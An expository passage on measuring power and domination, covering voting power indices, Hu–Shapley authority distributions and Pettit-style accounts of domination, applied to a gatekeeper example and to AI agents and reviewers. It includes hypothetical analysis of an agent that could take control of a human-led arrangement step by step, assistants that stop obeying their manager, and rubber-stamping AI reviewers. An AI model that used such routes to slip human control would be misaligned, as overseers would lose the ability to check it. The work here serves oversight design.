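In the original grids, the user and the bystander learned to navigate alongside an assistant that acted at random, and the researchers then froze both people's policies before training the actual assistant. In the revised version, both people follow a path-planning program, so they can walk around a new obstacle but never treat the assistant as something to bargain with or avoid. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also hold everyone else's policy fixed, because otherwise the rules of the acting agent's environment would keep changing.

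Holding a bystander's behaviour fixed could make the measured loss too large, because a real bystander might push the box back, complain to the user or switch the assistant off. It could also make the loss too small, because people change what they do to avoid trouble. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of how chatbots and similar assistants affect people other than their user, describes how people who share an account leave out sensitive details, delete their histories or stop using the assistant because the others might read their conversations. A measure that held their behaviour fixed would record no loss, because nobody stopped them from using the assistant as before.

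Letting the bystander adapt creates a different problem, because the measure can then miss the bystander's loss. Suppose that after years of finding the gate shut, W goes straight to room 1 without looking up. W's effective empowerment is then 0 bits even on a day when G opens the gate, so $D_B$ is 0 whether the comparison is with Open or with Shut. The estimate based on random moves would still give W 2 bits on that day, because it ignores W's habits. An evaluator needs both figures, since their difference is the part of the loss that would remain after someone opened the gate. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* allows for people who adjust to a robot's past behavior, but its capability measure then has the same problem. If the robot's model predicts that W will not try the other rooms, opening them adds nothing to W's score.

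## Voting power indices and influence between voters

Suppose three guards vote each morning on whether to open a gate fully, and it stays shut unless the vote passes. The chief guard has two votes, each of the two junior guards has one, and opening the gate takes three votes. If all three guards are in favour, each junior guard has an adversarial power of zero. This is the coalition problem that Piazza and colleagues warned about. Voting power indices avoid it because they consider every way the other guards could vote, not just the way they do vote.

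Game theorists call this a weighted voting game. Each voter has a weight, and any set of voters is a coalition. A coalition wins, meaning it can pass a proposal, if its combined weight reaches a quota. The guards have three winning coalitions: the chief with either junior guard, and all three together. The junior guards have only two votes between them, so they lose without the chief.

### How often one vote decides

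The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed a measure of voting power in 1946. Most researchers overlooked it, and several later reinvented parts of it, as Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, recount. One of them was the American jurist John Banzhaf, in 1965. Penrose's measure is the probability that a voter's choice decides the outcome if everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin:

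$$\psi_i = \frac{\text{number of coalitions of other voters that } i \text{ turns from losing to winning}}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

Here n is the number of voters, and each case in the numerator is a swing. For each guard, the other two can vote in four ways. The chief's vote decides the outcome unless both junior guards vote no, so the chief's power is 3/4. A junior guard's vote decides it only if the chief votes yes and the other junior guard votes no, so each junior guard's power is 1/4.

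Banzhaf was interested only in voters' relative power. The normalised Banzhaf index therefore divides each voter's figure by the total, here 5/4, which gives the chief 3/5 and each junior guard 1/5.

A voter's weight can be a very poor guide to its power. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy each had four votes in the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, Luxembourg had one, and the quota was 12. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes. Their weights were all even, so they could never total 11, and Luxembourg's power was zero.

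If everyone had voted by tossing coins, Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time. Penrose's measure corrects for this luck. It is ψ = 2r − 1, where r is the share of all possible combinations of votes in which a voter is on the winning side. The chief guard is on the winning side in seven of the eight combinations, so the guard's ψ is 2 × 7/8 − 1 = 3/4. Dahl's chameleon senator gains nothing under Penrose's measure because the measure doesn't use voting records.

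*Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gelman, 2003) defines a voter's power as the probability that the proposal passes if the voter says yes, minus the probability that it passes if the voter says no. This is Dahl's M with the group's decision in place of another person's response. The chief guard's power is 3/4 − 0 = 3/4, and a junior guard's is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

A voting power index measures the guards' power over the decision, but it does not measure how much the decision matters to anyone, including W, who has no vote. W's chance of getting the room it wants differs by 3/4 between an open gate and a shut one. The chief's vote therefore changes W's chances by 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 on average, and a junior guard's by 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If W only ever wanted room 1, all three guards would have the same voting power as before but no power over whether W gets what it wants.

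### Influence on the decision or a share of the prize

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the other standard index in 1954. Imagine the voters joining a coalition one at a time. The voter whose arrival first makes it a winning coalition is pivotal, and the Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which a given voter is pivotal:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{\text{number of orders in which } i \text{ is pivotal}}{n!}$$

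The three guards can join in six orders. In the two orders where the chief joins first, the next guard is pivotal, so each junior guard is pivotal once. The chief is pivotal in the other four. The chief's index is therefore 4/6 = 2/3, and each junior guard's is 1/6.

For the guards, the two indices are close (2/3 and 3/5 for the chief). Felsenthal and Machover argue that the indices measure different things, though researchers long treated them as rival estimates of the same quantity. Penrose's measure concerns influence over whether a proposal passes, which they call I-power. The Shapley–Shubik index concerns P-power, a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. The orders are only a way to calculate that share and need not describe how people vote.

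Penrose's measure is appropriate if the guards vote on whether to let W in because they disagree about whether W should be there. The gate opens or stays shut for everyone, so there is no prize to divide. If W instead offers a toll to be shared among the guards who vote yes, the chief's estimated share under the Shapley–Shubik index is two thirds. This division requires the guards to make a binding deal before they vote. A secret ballot would not change each guard's influence over the result, but the guards could not check whether anyone had kept to the deal, so the idea of a share would no longer apply.

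The distinction also affects comparisons between rules. If three people have one vote each, the Shapley–Shubik index gives each of them 1/3 under both majority rule and unanimity, because the shares of a prize always add up to 1. Penrose's measure gives each person 1/2 under majority rule but only 1/4 under unanimity, where a person's vote affects the outcome only if both of the others vote yes. Riker's observation that the total power to get one's way is fixed is therefore true of the Shapley–Shubik index but not of Penrose's measure. Testing whether a new rule has made everybody less able to decide anything requires Penrose's measure before normalisation.

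Felsenthal and Machover doubt that anyone can make P-power fully coherent, because there is no convincing general theory of how more than two players would bargain. They are harsher about hybrids of the two ideas, such as the Johnston index. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes this index as giving one unit of power to every winning coalition that some member could break, then splitting the unit among the members who could break it. For the guards this gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, the same as the Shapley–Shubik index. Agreement on a small example is therefore poor evidence that two indices measure the same thing.

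In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman objected that most votes do not involve dividing spoils. He split a voter's influence into the power to prevent action, which is the probability that the voter is decisive given that the proposal passes, and the power to initiate action, which is the same probability given that the proposal fails.

The guards' vote passes in three of the eight possible cases. The chief could reverse all three, so the chief's power to prevent is 1, while each junior guard could reverse only one, for a power of 1/3. The vote fails in the other five cases. The chief could reverse three of them, so the chief's power to initiate is 3/5, while each junior guard could reverse one, for a power of 1/5. Penrose's measure is the harmonic mean of a voter's two powers, which for the chief is 2 ÷ (1 + 5/3) = 3/4.

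Coleman's split is useful because a single number doesn't show whether an agent can make things happen or only stop them. A person who must approve everything an AI system does has a power to prevent of 1, but may have very little power to get anything done.

### Two copies of one model

If two copies of one AI model that always vote the same way replace the junior guards, the rule still lists three voters, but only two decisions are independent. One is the copies' shared vote, and the other is the vote of the chief guard, who is the large voter. The gate opens only if both are yes.

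| Measure | Large voter, others independent | Each small voter, independent | Large voter, others identical | The identical pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Penrose | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Power to prevent | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Power to initiate | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The chief's Shapley–Shubik share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the weights and the quota are unchanged. The chief keeps an absolute veto but loses nearly half of the power to initiate. Before, a chief who wanted the gate open needed to persuade only one of the two guards. Now there is only one person the chief can persuade, and no alternative if that person refuses.

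Felsenthal and Machover explain Penrose's measure with a thought experiment that also shows where the pair's extra power comes from. Suppose you gain £1 million if the vote passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and a guard offers to sell you the right to cast their vote. The most you should pay is the guard's Penrose power times £1 million: £750,000 for the chief's vote and £250,000 for a junior guard's. If you already own one junior vote, the second is worth nothing, since the chief needs only one of them. If the payoffs are reversed, one junior vote is still worth £250,000, but the two together are worth £750,000 because they amount to a veto. Whoever trains or hacks the model behind both copies gets that veto.

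Copies of a model don't always agree, since they may have different instructions or answer with some randomness. Suppose two copies each vote yes half the time and agree with probability c. The chief is decisive unless both vote no, which happens with probability c/2, so the chief's power is 1 − c/2. That is 0.75 for independent votes, when c is 1/2, and 0.55 for copies that agree 90% of the time. Perfect agreement would reduce it only a little further, to 0.5.

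In larger groups, a bloc of votes can have much more power than its share of the weight. Suppose 1,000 people have one vote each, a company runs 250 identical AI agents that have one vote each and vote as a bloc, and a proposal needs 626 of the 1,250 votes. The agents decide the outcome whenever between 376 and 625 people vote yes. If each person votes by tossing a fair coin, the number in favour is almost always within a few dozen of 500, so the bloc has a Penrose power of practically 1 with a fifth of the votes.

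The Shapley–Shubik index gives the same agents only 250/1,001, or about 1/4. The gap comes from what each calculation implies about the people. The Shapley–Shubik figure equals the chance of being decisive if all voters share an unknown leaning, so that each votes yes with the same probability p, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The number of people in favour is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, and in 250 of those 1,001 cases the agents decide. (It works for the guards too. The number of junior guards in favour is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and the chief is decisive in the last two cases.)

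Actual voters are somewhere in between. If support among the 1,000 people varied around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the agents would decide nearly 80% of votes. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of voting at the International Monetary Fund, uses only the Banzhaf index. It cites earlier evidence that the Shapley–Shubik index understates the largest member's influence in bodies with a few large voters and many small ones.

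### Do the coin tosses matter?

Measures of voting power therefore depend on how voters behave together. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, point out that power indices depend on a statistical model of voting, usually the coin-toss model, even though they look like pure mathematical definitions. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested that model on real elections and rejected it.

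If n people vote by tossing coins, the chance that one vote decides the result is about 0.8/√n, or 1 in 1,250 for a million voters. Under this assumption, large electorates would produce extremely close results. But real voters' opinions swing together because people react to the same recessions and scandals. If the expected result is 50% with a standard error of three percentage points, however many people vote, the chance that one vote decides it is about 13.3/n, or 1 in 75,000 for a million voters. Multiplying the number of voters by 100 divides the chance by 10 under the first model and by 100 under the second.

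The models also differ in how close they predict elections will be. If the typical margin, as a share of the vote, is proportional to $n^{\alpha}$, the coin-tossing model predicts α = −0.5, and a model in which swings affect everyone equally predicts α = 0. Gelman and colleagues estimated α at −0.16 for US presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000. In elections to US state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national parliaments, α was also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

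They then checked whether shared swings were responsible. For each presidential election, they shifted the results so that the national vote was tied, then randomly assigned the 435 congressional districts to artificial states. This removed any tendency of a nation, region or state to move together, and α was −0.494, almost exactly what coin tossing predicts. The problem is therefore the independence assumption, not the mathematics of the indices.

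Penrose thought a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million, because in his model, votes proportional to population would give individual voters in large countries too much power. Gelman and colleagues conclude that proportional votes, which would give the larger nation a hundred times as many, are basically fair.

Defenders of the indices reply that this criticism misunderstands their purpose. For Felsenthal and Machover, an index measures the power that a voter gets from the rule alone. It should leave out the voter's friends, diplomatic skill and opinions for the same reason that the law should ignore them when it treats people equally. When the EU gave its four largest members equal weights in 1995, it made the rule treat them equally, but it did not make them equally influential and did not mean to. The indices are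 meant for designing rules, judging how much of a voter's actual influence comes from the rule, and making long-term estimates when future disputes are unknown.

Gelman and colleagues do not object to judging a voting rule without looking at particular voters, but they argue that treating all voters equally does not require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every voter the same role and still let neighbours tend to agree. If that pattern appears in every electoral system they examined, ignoring it is an error rather than a form of impartiality.

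Experiments do not settle the disagreement. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, participants in supervised online chat rooms bargained with blocks of votes, and two standard indices reflected the power of those blocks while other indices and simple proportionality did not. But the experiment by design excluded most political forces other than vote trading, and shared loyalties and shared news cause problems for the indices in real elections. On LiquidFeedback, a platform where members of Germany's Pirate Party could delegate their votes to each other, a few people held many delegated votes. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) reports that the usual indices understated these people's power to change results. They used only part of this power because they tended to vote with the majority.

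For AI voters, the critics have the better case. Felsenthal and Machover's argument is strongest when the designer of a voting rule can't know who will agree with whom, but someone who sets up a committee of AI agents knows which of them run on the same model. Felsenthal and Machover also allow a voter to be a bloc of people who always act as one, so by their own standards two identical agents should count as a single voter. Copies that agree nine times out of ten don't fit that definition, so the designer has to measure how much they agree.

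### Who influences the voters

These figures measure a voter's power over the result of a vote. They leave out Riker's other kind of power, one voter's power over another. Suppose one junior guard always votes the way the chief does. The chief then controls three votes and can open or shut the gate alone, but an index calculated from the weights still gives the chief 2/3 or 3/5.

Several models therefore separate what people want from how they vote. Felsenthal and Machover mention *A Theory of Decisional Power* (1982), in which Cornelis Hoede and Reinier Bakker distinguish a person's inclination from the vote that person casts after being influenced by others. If we apply Penrose's measure to the guards' inclinations instead of their votes, the chief's power is 1 and both junior guards have none. The junior guard whom nobody influences has lost a power of 1/4 because of the relationship between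 the other two guards.

Michel Grabisch and Agnieszka Rusinowska's model has the same two stages, with everyone giving an initial yes or no and then a final one. One can then apply the swing test to each pair of agents by measuring how often a change in A's initial opinion changes B's final one. The chief has a power of 1 over the obedient guard and 0 over the independent one. This is power over in the full sense, with one number for each pair. In *Measuring satisfaction in societies with opinion leaders and mediators*, Molinero, Riquelme and Serna (2016) note that any index for ordinary voting games can similarly become a measure for influence models, but they leave open which would be worth using.

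A table of pairs leaves a further problem. If A influences B and B influences C, some of B's power over C is really A's. Hu and Shapley (2003), in *On authority distributions in organizations*, start by giving every member of an organisation a command game, a voting game that determines which coalitions that member has to obey. The authority distribution then combines these games into one number per member. Milchtaich, Peretz and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Authority Measure for Opinion Dynamics*, set out the calculation, which has two steps:

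1. For each member i, compute the Shapley–Shubik index of everyone in i's command game. These figures add up to 1 and form row i of a table P, so P(i, j) is how much of i's decision j controls.
2. Find the numbers $\pi_j$, adding up to 1, for which $\pi_j = \sum_i \pi_i P(i,j)$.

The second step is deliberately circular. A member's authority is the sum of their influence over each member, weighted by the influenced member's own authority, so influence over members with more authority counts for more.

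### A human and two agents

Suppose a human has two AI agents. The human does whatever a majority of the three favours, agent 1 obeys the human, and agent 2 obeys agent 1. In the human's command game, the three have equal weight, so each has a power index of 1/3. The human has complete control in agent 1's command game, and agent 1 has complete control in agent 2's.

| Whose decision | Human's control | Agent 1's control | Agent 2's control |
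|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let h, a and b be the authority of the human, agent 1 and agent 2. Reading down the columns gives

$$h = \tfrac{1}{3}h + a, \qquad a = \tfrac{1}{3}h + b, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{3}h$$

so b is h/3 and a is 2h/3. Since the three add up to 1, the human has 1/2, agent 1 has 1/3 and agent 2 has 1/6.

One way to picture this is to trace responsibility backwards from any decision to whoever controlled it, then to whoever controlled that member, and so on. A trail that reaches agent 2 always goes to agent 1 next, then to the human, and from the human to any of the three with equal probability. In the long run, the trail spends half of its steps at the human and a sixth at agent 2. Agent 2 commands nobody directly, so its share comes entirely from its vote in the majority that controls the human.

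The result depends on how many rounds of updating are considered. The calculation describes a single round, in which all three hear each other's opinions and then update at the same moment. Milchtaich and colleagues also allow the modeller to consider the opinions after many rounds. If the human starts with yes and both agents with no, the human is outvoted in the first round and switches to no. Agent 1 has meanwhile obeyed the human and switched to yes, but it is now alone, and within two more rounds everyone says no. From all eight starting points, the three end up with whatever the majority thought at first. Each of them therefore has 1/3 of the power over the final opinion, and the agents' obedience gives the human no advantage.

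If the agents update before the human counts opinions, agent 1 adopts the human's view, agent 2 adopts agent 1's, and the human finds unanimous support. The human then has an authority of 1 and each agent has an authority of 0. The human presumably consulted two agents to get independent advice, but gets none.

Hu and Shapley also ask which coalitions can take control of a whole organisation in several steps, by commanding some members and then using them to command others. The human can do this by commanding agent 1 and then, with agent 1's support, everyone else. Agent 1 can also do it if it acts on its own once, because it can command agent 2 and the two agents can then outvote the human. Agent 2 alone commands nobody. Since the human and agent 1 can each take control alone, the Shapley–Shubik index of this takeover game is 1/2 for each of them and 0 for agent 2.

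| What the modeller counts | Human | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, all update together | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Final opinions after many rounds | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Agents update before the human decides | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Who could take control step by step | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last row is the most informative for someone who wants to keep the human in charge. It shows a weakness in the arrangement, which is that agent 1, who is under the human's command, has a subordinate, agent 2, who also advises the human. The human can fix this by no longer counting agent 2's opinion separately from agent 1's, or by making agent 2 answer to the human.

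### Agents that stop obeying

Milchtaich and colleagues prove that the authority distribution is the only measure that meets three conditions: total authority is fixed, members' names don't matter, and a member's authority depends only on that member's influence over others, weighted by those others' authority. The measure fails to capture something important, even though the conditions seem reasonable.

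In one of Hu and Shapley's examples, member 1 commands member 2, and either of them can command member 3. If these members are a manager, an AI assistant and a worker, the worker's row in the table is split equally between the manager and the assistant. But the assistant ends up with no authority, because all its power over the worker goes to the manager who commands it. This seems right for an assistant that only passes on orders.

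Now suppose the assistant follows the manager's opinion 1% of the time and its own opinion otherwise. Milchtaich and colleagues' version allows this because it treats a final opinion as a probability. The manager follows nobody else's opinion, so a trail of responsibility that reaches the manager stays there. A trail that starts with the assistant may stay there for a hundred steps, but it eventually reaches the manager. The manager's authority is therefore still 1 and the assistant's is still 0, even though the manager may have had almost no part in the orders the worker follows.

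As the assistant becomes more independent, the score stays at zero until the assistant stops listening to the manager altogether, and then it is undefined. At that point the manager and the assistant are separate sources of authority, and Milchtaich and colleagues see no meaningful way to compare them. The assistant's row in the table is more useful to an evaluator, because it shows the manager's control falling steadily from 1 to 0.

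A chatbot with many users shows the opposite tendency. Suppose each of ten people does whatever the chatbot recommends, and the chatbot recommends whatever most of the ten favoured before. Each person has a tenth of the control over the chatbot, and the chatbot fully controls each person, so the chatbot's authority is 1/2 and each person's is 1/20. The chatbot's authority would still be 1/2 with a million users. This figure partly captures the power of a shared adviser, but, like the obeyed announcer's 2 bits, it doesn't depend on why people obey.

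### Use with AI agents

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have computed Shapley–Shubik, Banzhaf or Hu–Shapley scores for working AI agents. Part of the difficulty is the amount of calculation, since 30 voters can form more than a billion coalitions. In *InfluenceNet*, Kempinski and Kachman (2025) train neural networks to estimate the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices for voting games quickly, with multi-agent systems in mind.

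The closest application is a score based on coalitions in *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which examined 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. The paper listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and worked out the minimal coalitions for each. A minimal coalition is a group of participants who can bring about the outcome together but could not if any member were missing. The participants are the user, the AI assistant and any AI reviewer or additional agents.

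For each outcome, a participant scores 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal coalition it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. The participant's score is the average over all outcomes. When Codex has to ask for approval, the assistant can bring about 318 outcomes alone and another 279 together with the user, so its score is (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764, and the user's is 0.233. With full access, the assistant can bring about all 599 alone and scores 1. Full access mainly removes the user from the 279 outcomes that used to need both participants. It adds only two outcomes to what the system can do.

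Chen and colleagues explain why they did not use the Shapley value, on which the Shapley–Shubik index is based. Suppose A can bring about an outcome alone, and B and C can do so only together. The Shapley value is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. The score Chen and colleagues use instead is 1 for A and 1/2 each for B and C, because A's ability to act alone doesn't shrink when somebody else can also act. This is a good reason to prefer their score when the question is what an agent could do. The score also has no fixed total, so adding a participant doesn't by itself make another's power look smaller.

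But the score also ignores how many alternatives a participant has, as Chen and colleagues state. The three guards would all get 1/2, because each belongs to a minimal coalition of two. The score therefore doesn't distinguish the chief, without whom nothing passes, from a junior guard the others can replace.

The problem with copies also arises when the reviewer is an AI model. In Gemini CLI's default mode, an AI reviewer raises the average number of participants needed per outcome from 1.857 to 2.837. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they count every reviewer as a separate participant, however independent or careful it is, and mention evidence that human approvers accept most requests. Suppose an outcome requires both an assistant and one reviewer, and the reviewer approves 95% of requests whatever they contain. The assistant's choice then decides the outcome 95% of the time, but its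 score is 1/2, the same as with a reviewer who refuses half of all requests.

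## Whether the measures detect dominance

The measures need to handle cases such as a reviewer who hardly restrains an AI agent because he approves almost everything, and a gatekeeper who has never blocked anything but could. To decide which measures handle these cases correctly, we need an account of dominance that doesn't come from any of them. Political philosophers have developed several accounts of what they call domination, mostly with slaveholders, husbands and employers in mind.

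### Power that doesn't have to be used

Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) starts from ancient Rome, where a slave counted as unfree however much the master let him do. For Pettit, one agent interferes with another's choice if it removes an option, attaches a penalty to it, misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do one of these things. It dominates the other if it has the power to interfere more or less at will in choices that matter for a decent life, such as where to live or what to say. Pettit counts employees as dominated if their employer could fire them for their opinions, even if the employer lets everyone speak freely at election time, because they still speak with the employer's permission.

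Pettit's earlier article *The instability of freedom as noninterference* compares three views of freedom that fit the gatekeeper example. For Thomas Hobbes, W is free if the room it wants is open. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by no longer wanting to leave, so he required every door to be open, wanted or not. Pettit also requires that nobody has the power to block the doors. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes a version that counts jamming or hiding a door as well as closing it, if the doorkeeper would lose little by doing so.

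*What is arbitrary power?* (2017) describes a disagreement among philosophers about what makes power unchecked. Frank Lovett holds that power is unchecked when nothing constrains it. Pettit's early view was that power is unchecked when nothing forces it to track the interests of the people subject to it, and Pettit's more recent view is that it is unchecked when those people don't control it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives an example from Lovett on which these views disagree. A ruling group agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favour the group, but Lovett thinks there is less domination because nobody is subject to the group's whims any more. On Pettit's recent view, the other groups still control nothing. Lovett's early account also requires that the weaker party would be worse off for leaving the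 relationship, since a worker who could find an equally good job tomorrow has little to fear from the boss.

The sociologist Steven Lukes argues in *Power and Economics* that power can work without observable conflict, by shaping what people believe and want. One of his examples is the 2001 repeal of the US estate tax. Campaigners called the tax a "death tax", and many people who would never have paid it came to believe that it was against their interests. An observer who looked only at whether these people got what they wanted would find nothing wrong. Lukes's critics reply that it is presumptuous to tell people that they have interests they don't recognise.

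### If everyone is dominated

The main objection to Pettit's account is that it implies domination is everywhere. Keith Dowding points out that whatever a person might do, some group of other people could always stop it by acting together. A gentle giant could overpower most of his neighbours, and a nurse could harm any patient. If all of these people dominate others, domination is a permanent part of social life and there is little point in complaining about it. The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes a similar objection and calls Pettit's view "possibilism".

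Pettit replies that there is a difference between an agent who can interfere with you and the possibility that such an agent will one day exist. You should worry about a possible future agent only in proportion to how likely it is to exist. An actual agent's power over you gives you a further ground for complaint, no matter how unlikely the agent is to use it. Pettit adds that agents don't have this power unless they know about it. When you walk into a café full of hostile racists, they dominate you as a group if each knows that the others would back up anyone who told you to leave. Students who dislike their professor could also drive the professor out, but they don't normally dominate the professor, because none of them can count on the others to join in.

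*Preserving Republican Freedom* instead uses probability to judge institutions by how likely they make it that nobody holds such power. Multiplying the harm G could do by the probability that G does it is a different calculation, which would give zero for a gatekeeper who is certain to leave the gate open.

Dorothea Gädeke argues in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* that the capacity to interfere is still far too broad a test of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has escaped from slavery and robs an elderly slaveholder. The robber has power over the slaveholder for a few minutes, but law and custom still favor the slaveholder. Gädeke therefore ties domination to lasting inequalities of status. Icardi (2025) argues in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* that some of Kolodny's objections lose their force on this view, because the ability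 to interfere no longer counts as domination by itself.

Although these accounts differ, a measure based on them would have to meet roughly the following conditions:

- It stays high when G has power over W and doesn't use it.
- It doesn't fall when G starts to use that power.
- It is zero when no agent could have kept the gate open.
- It doesn't fall just because W no longer wants what G withholds.
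- It falls when something other than G's own goodwill restrains G, especially if W controls the restraint.
- It is low for passing strangers, for trivial interference and for relationships that W can easily leave.

### Four variants of the gate

We can test the measures against these conditions by changing the gatekeeper example. Unless stated otherwise, G can still choose Open, Half or Shut, and W is equally likely to want any of the four rooms. Transfer empowerment is measured from G's move to the room W enters, and POWER is calculated for W. Disempowerment is how much less effective empowerment W has after G's move than with an open gate. The voting index is Penrose's measure, applied to the decision whether to shut the gate.

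**G can shut the gate but never does.** G's three moves give it 0.585 bits of transfer empowerment, its adversarial power is 3/4, and its voting index is 1 because it decides alone. All three measures depend on what G could do. W's POWER is 1, the highest possible value, because it is calculated with G's strategy held fixed, and that strategy is to leave the gate open. Disempowerment is 0 for the same reason.

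People who live with this kind of power often adapt to it. Suppose W bakes G a cake every week because W fears that G will otherwise shut the gate, although G would leave it open anyway. G's power leaves W worse off by a cake a week, but W's POWER is still 1, because the best reply to a G that never shuts the gate is to bake nothing.

If a storm shuts the gate, only room 1 is reachable and G can do nothing about it. W's POWER falls to 1/4. Transfer empowerment and adversarial power are 0, because nothing G does makes any difference to W. Disempowerment is also 0, because the storm would also shut the gate under G's reference policy. The voting index is 0 if the modeller has noticed that the gate is jammed, but 1 if it is computed from the house rules, which still put G in charge of the gate.

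These zeros depend on the modeller not listing the storm as an agent. If the storm is a player whose only moves are Open and Shut, it has 0.56 bits of transfer empowerment over W, and W loses 2 bits when it shuts the gate. The formulas don't distinguish the weather from a person. For Pettit, an agent is a system that reliably brings about some goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. A storm does not fit this definition, but an AI system that plans its way to a goal does. Hamilton discusses the opposing view of Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. They accept that a bank could dominate its customers through an algorithm that decides on loans.

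How far back the model starts also affects who gets a score. Suppose G runs a café in room 1 and does very well out of the storm. The political theorist Brian Barry would call this luck, meaning that G gets what it wants without trying. He would reserve "power" for the ability to overcome opposition. Dowding extends the idea of luck to "systematic luck", which people have when the structure of society keeps favouring them. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, object that the idea of systematic luck takes this structure as given, when powerful people's choices helped create and maintain it.

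Lukes's test is whether someone could have acted otherwise and made a difference. Perhaps G decided a year earlier not to fit a bar that would have held the gate open, when there was a one-in-five chance of such a storm. A model that starts on the day of the storm gives G a score of zero, but one that starts with the decision about the bar attributes to G an expected loss of 1/5 × 3/4 = 0.15 in W's POWER.

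**W has come to want only room 1** after years of G keeping the gate shut. W now goes to room 1 and is satisfied whatever G does, so transfer empowerment and adversarial power are both 0. Disempowerment is also 0, because W's behaviour would be just as predictable with the gate open. W's POWER is 1 if the modeller updates the distribution of goals to match what W now wants, and 1/4 if the modeller keeps the original four. Only the voting index is unaffected, staying at 1 because it doesn't involve W.

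A model that covers a longer period can recover part of the loss. Suppose G either shuts or opens the gate for a year, after which it stays open for good. W wants only room 1 after a year of Shut, but any of the four rooms after a year of Open. With only these two choices, the transfer empowerment from G's choice to the room W enters afterwards is 0.56 bits. But any measure based on W's later reward is still 0, because W gets what it wants in both cases. Hamilton argues that social media algorithms dominate people in this way, by shaping how they see the world while leaving them few means of holding anyone accountable. A measure based on whether users get the posts they want would not detect this domination.

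**G needs a second agent's agreement.** The gate stays open unless G asks for Half or Shut and another agent, C, agrees. G isn't currently asking for either, so W's POWER is 1 and disempowerment is 0. The voting index is 1/2 for both G and C, because each one's vote matters only if the other votes to close.

The other two measures depend on how C behaves. If C never agrees, G's transfer empowerment and adversarial power are both 0. If C always agrees, G can again bring about Open, Half or Shut, so transfer empowerment is 0.585 bits and adversarial power is 3/4, as they would be without C. If C decides by tossing a coin, adversarial power halves to 3/8, but transfer empowerment falls much further, to about 0.11 bits, because someone who sees only which room W enters can then learn very little about what G asked for.

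Whether C's veto protects W from domination depends on which account of unchecked power is right. Lovett counts a reliable, publicly known rule that G must get C's agreement as a constraint, whoever C is. On Pettit's recent view, the rule does little for W unless W has some control over C. If the test is whether power tracks W's interests, the veto helps only if C uses it when W would lose out. None of the five measures includes W's control over C, so they would be the same whether W appointed C or C was G's cousin, provided C behaved the same way in both cases.

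C must also be able to use the veto in practice. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's test to a hypothetical AI system far more capable than its overseers and argues that a formal right to override it is not enough if nobody can exercise that right. With existing institutions, the remedy for domination is to replace officials or narrow their powers. Domination is much harder to remedy when it comes from the difference in ability itself.

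### The results together

In the table, C tosses a coin. The figures of 0.585 bits apply when G can choose Half as well as Open and Shut. If G could choose only Open or Shut, they would be 0.56 bits. The last three rows cover the obeyed announcer, the gate that G has already shut, and the same gate with Shut as the reference policy.

| Case | Transfer empowerment (bits) | W's POWER | Adversarial power | Disempowerment (bits) | Voting index |
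|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G never shuts the gate | 0.585 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1 |
| A storm shuts the gate | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate shut, W wants only room 1 | 0 | 1, or 1/4 on its old goals | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| G needs C's agreement | 0.11 | 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| W obeys G's announcements | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| G has already shut the gate | 0.585 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| The same, compared with Shut | 0.585 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

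The calculation of the announcer's adversarial power assumes, as before, that G calls out the room W wants. The disempowerment is 2 bits because W's move is entirely predictable once G has spoken.

W's POWER and disempowerment both describe the situation that G's behaviour leaves W in, so neither shows a loss when G is idle. W's POWER does not attribute a loss to anyone, since it is 1/4 whether G or a storm shut the gate. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* defines disempowerment by changing only the assistant's policy. This correctly excludes the storm's effect, but it makes the result depend on the reference policy.

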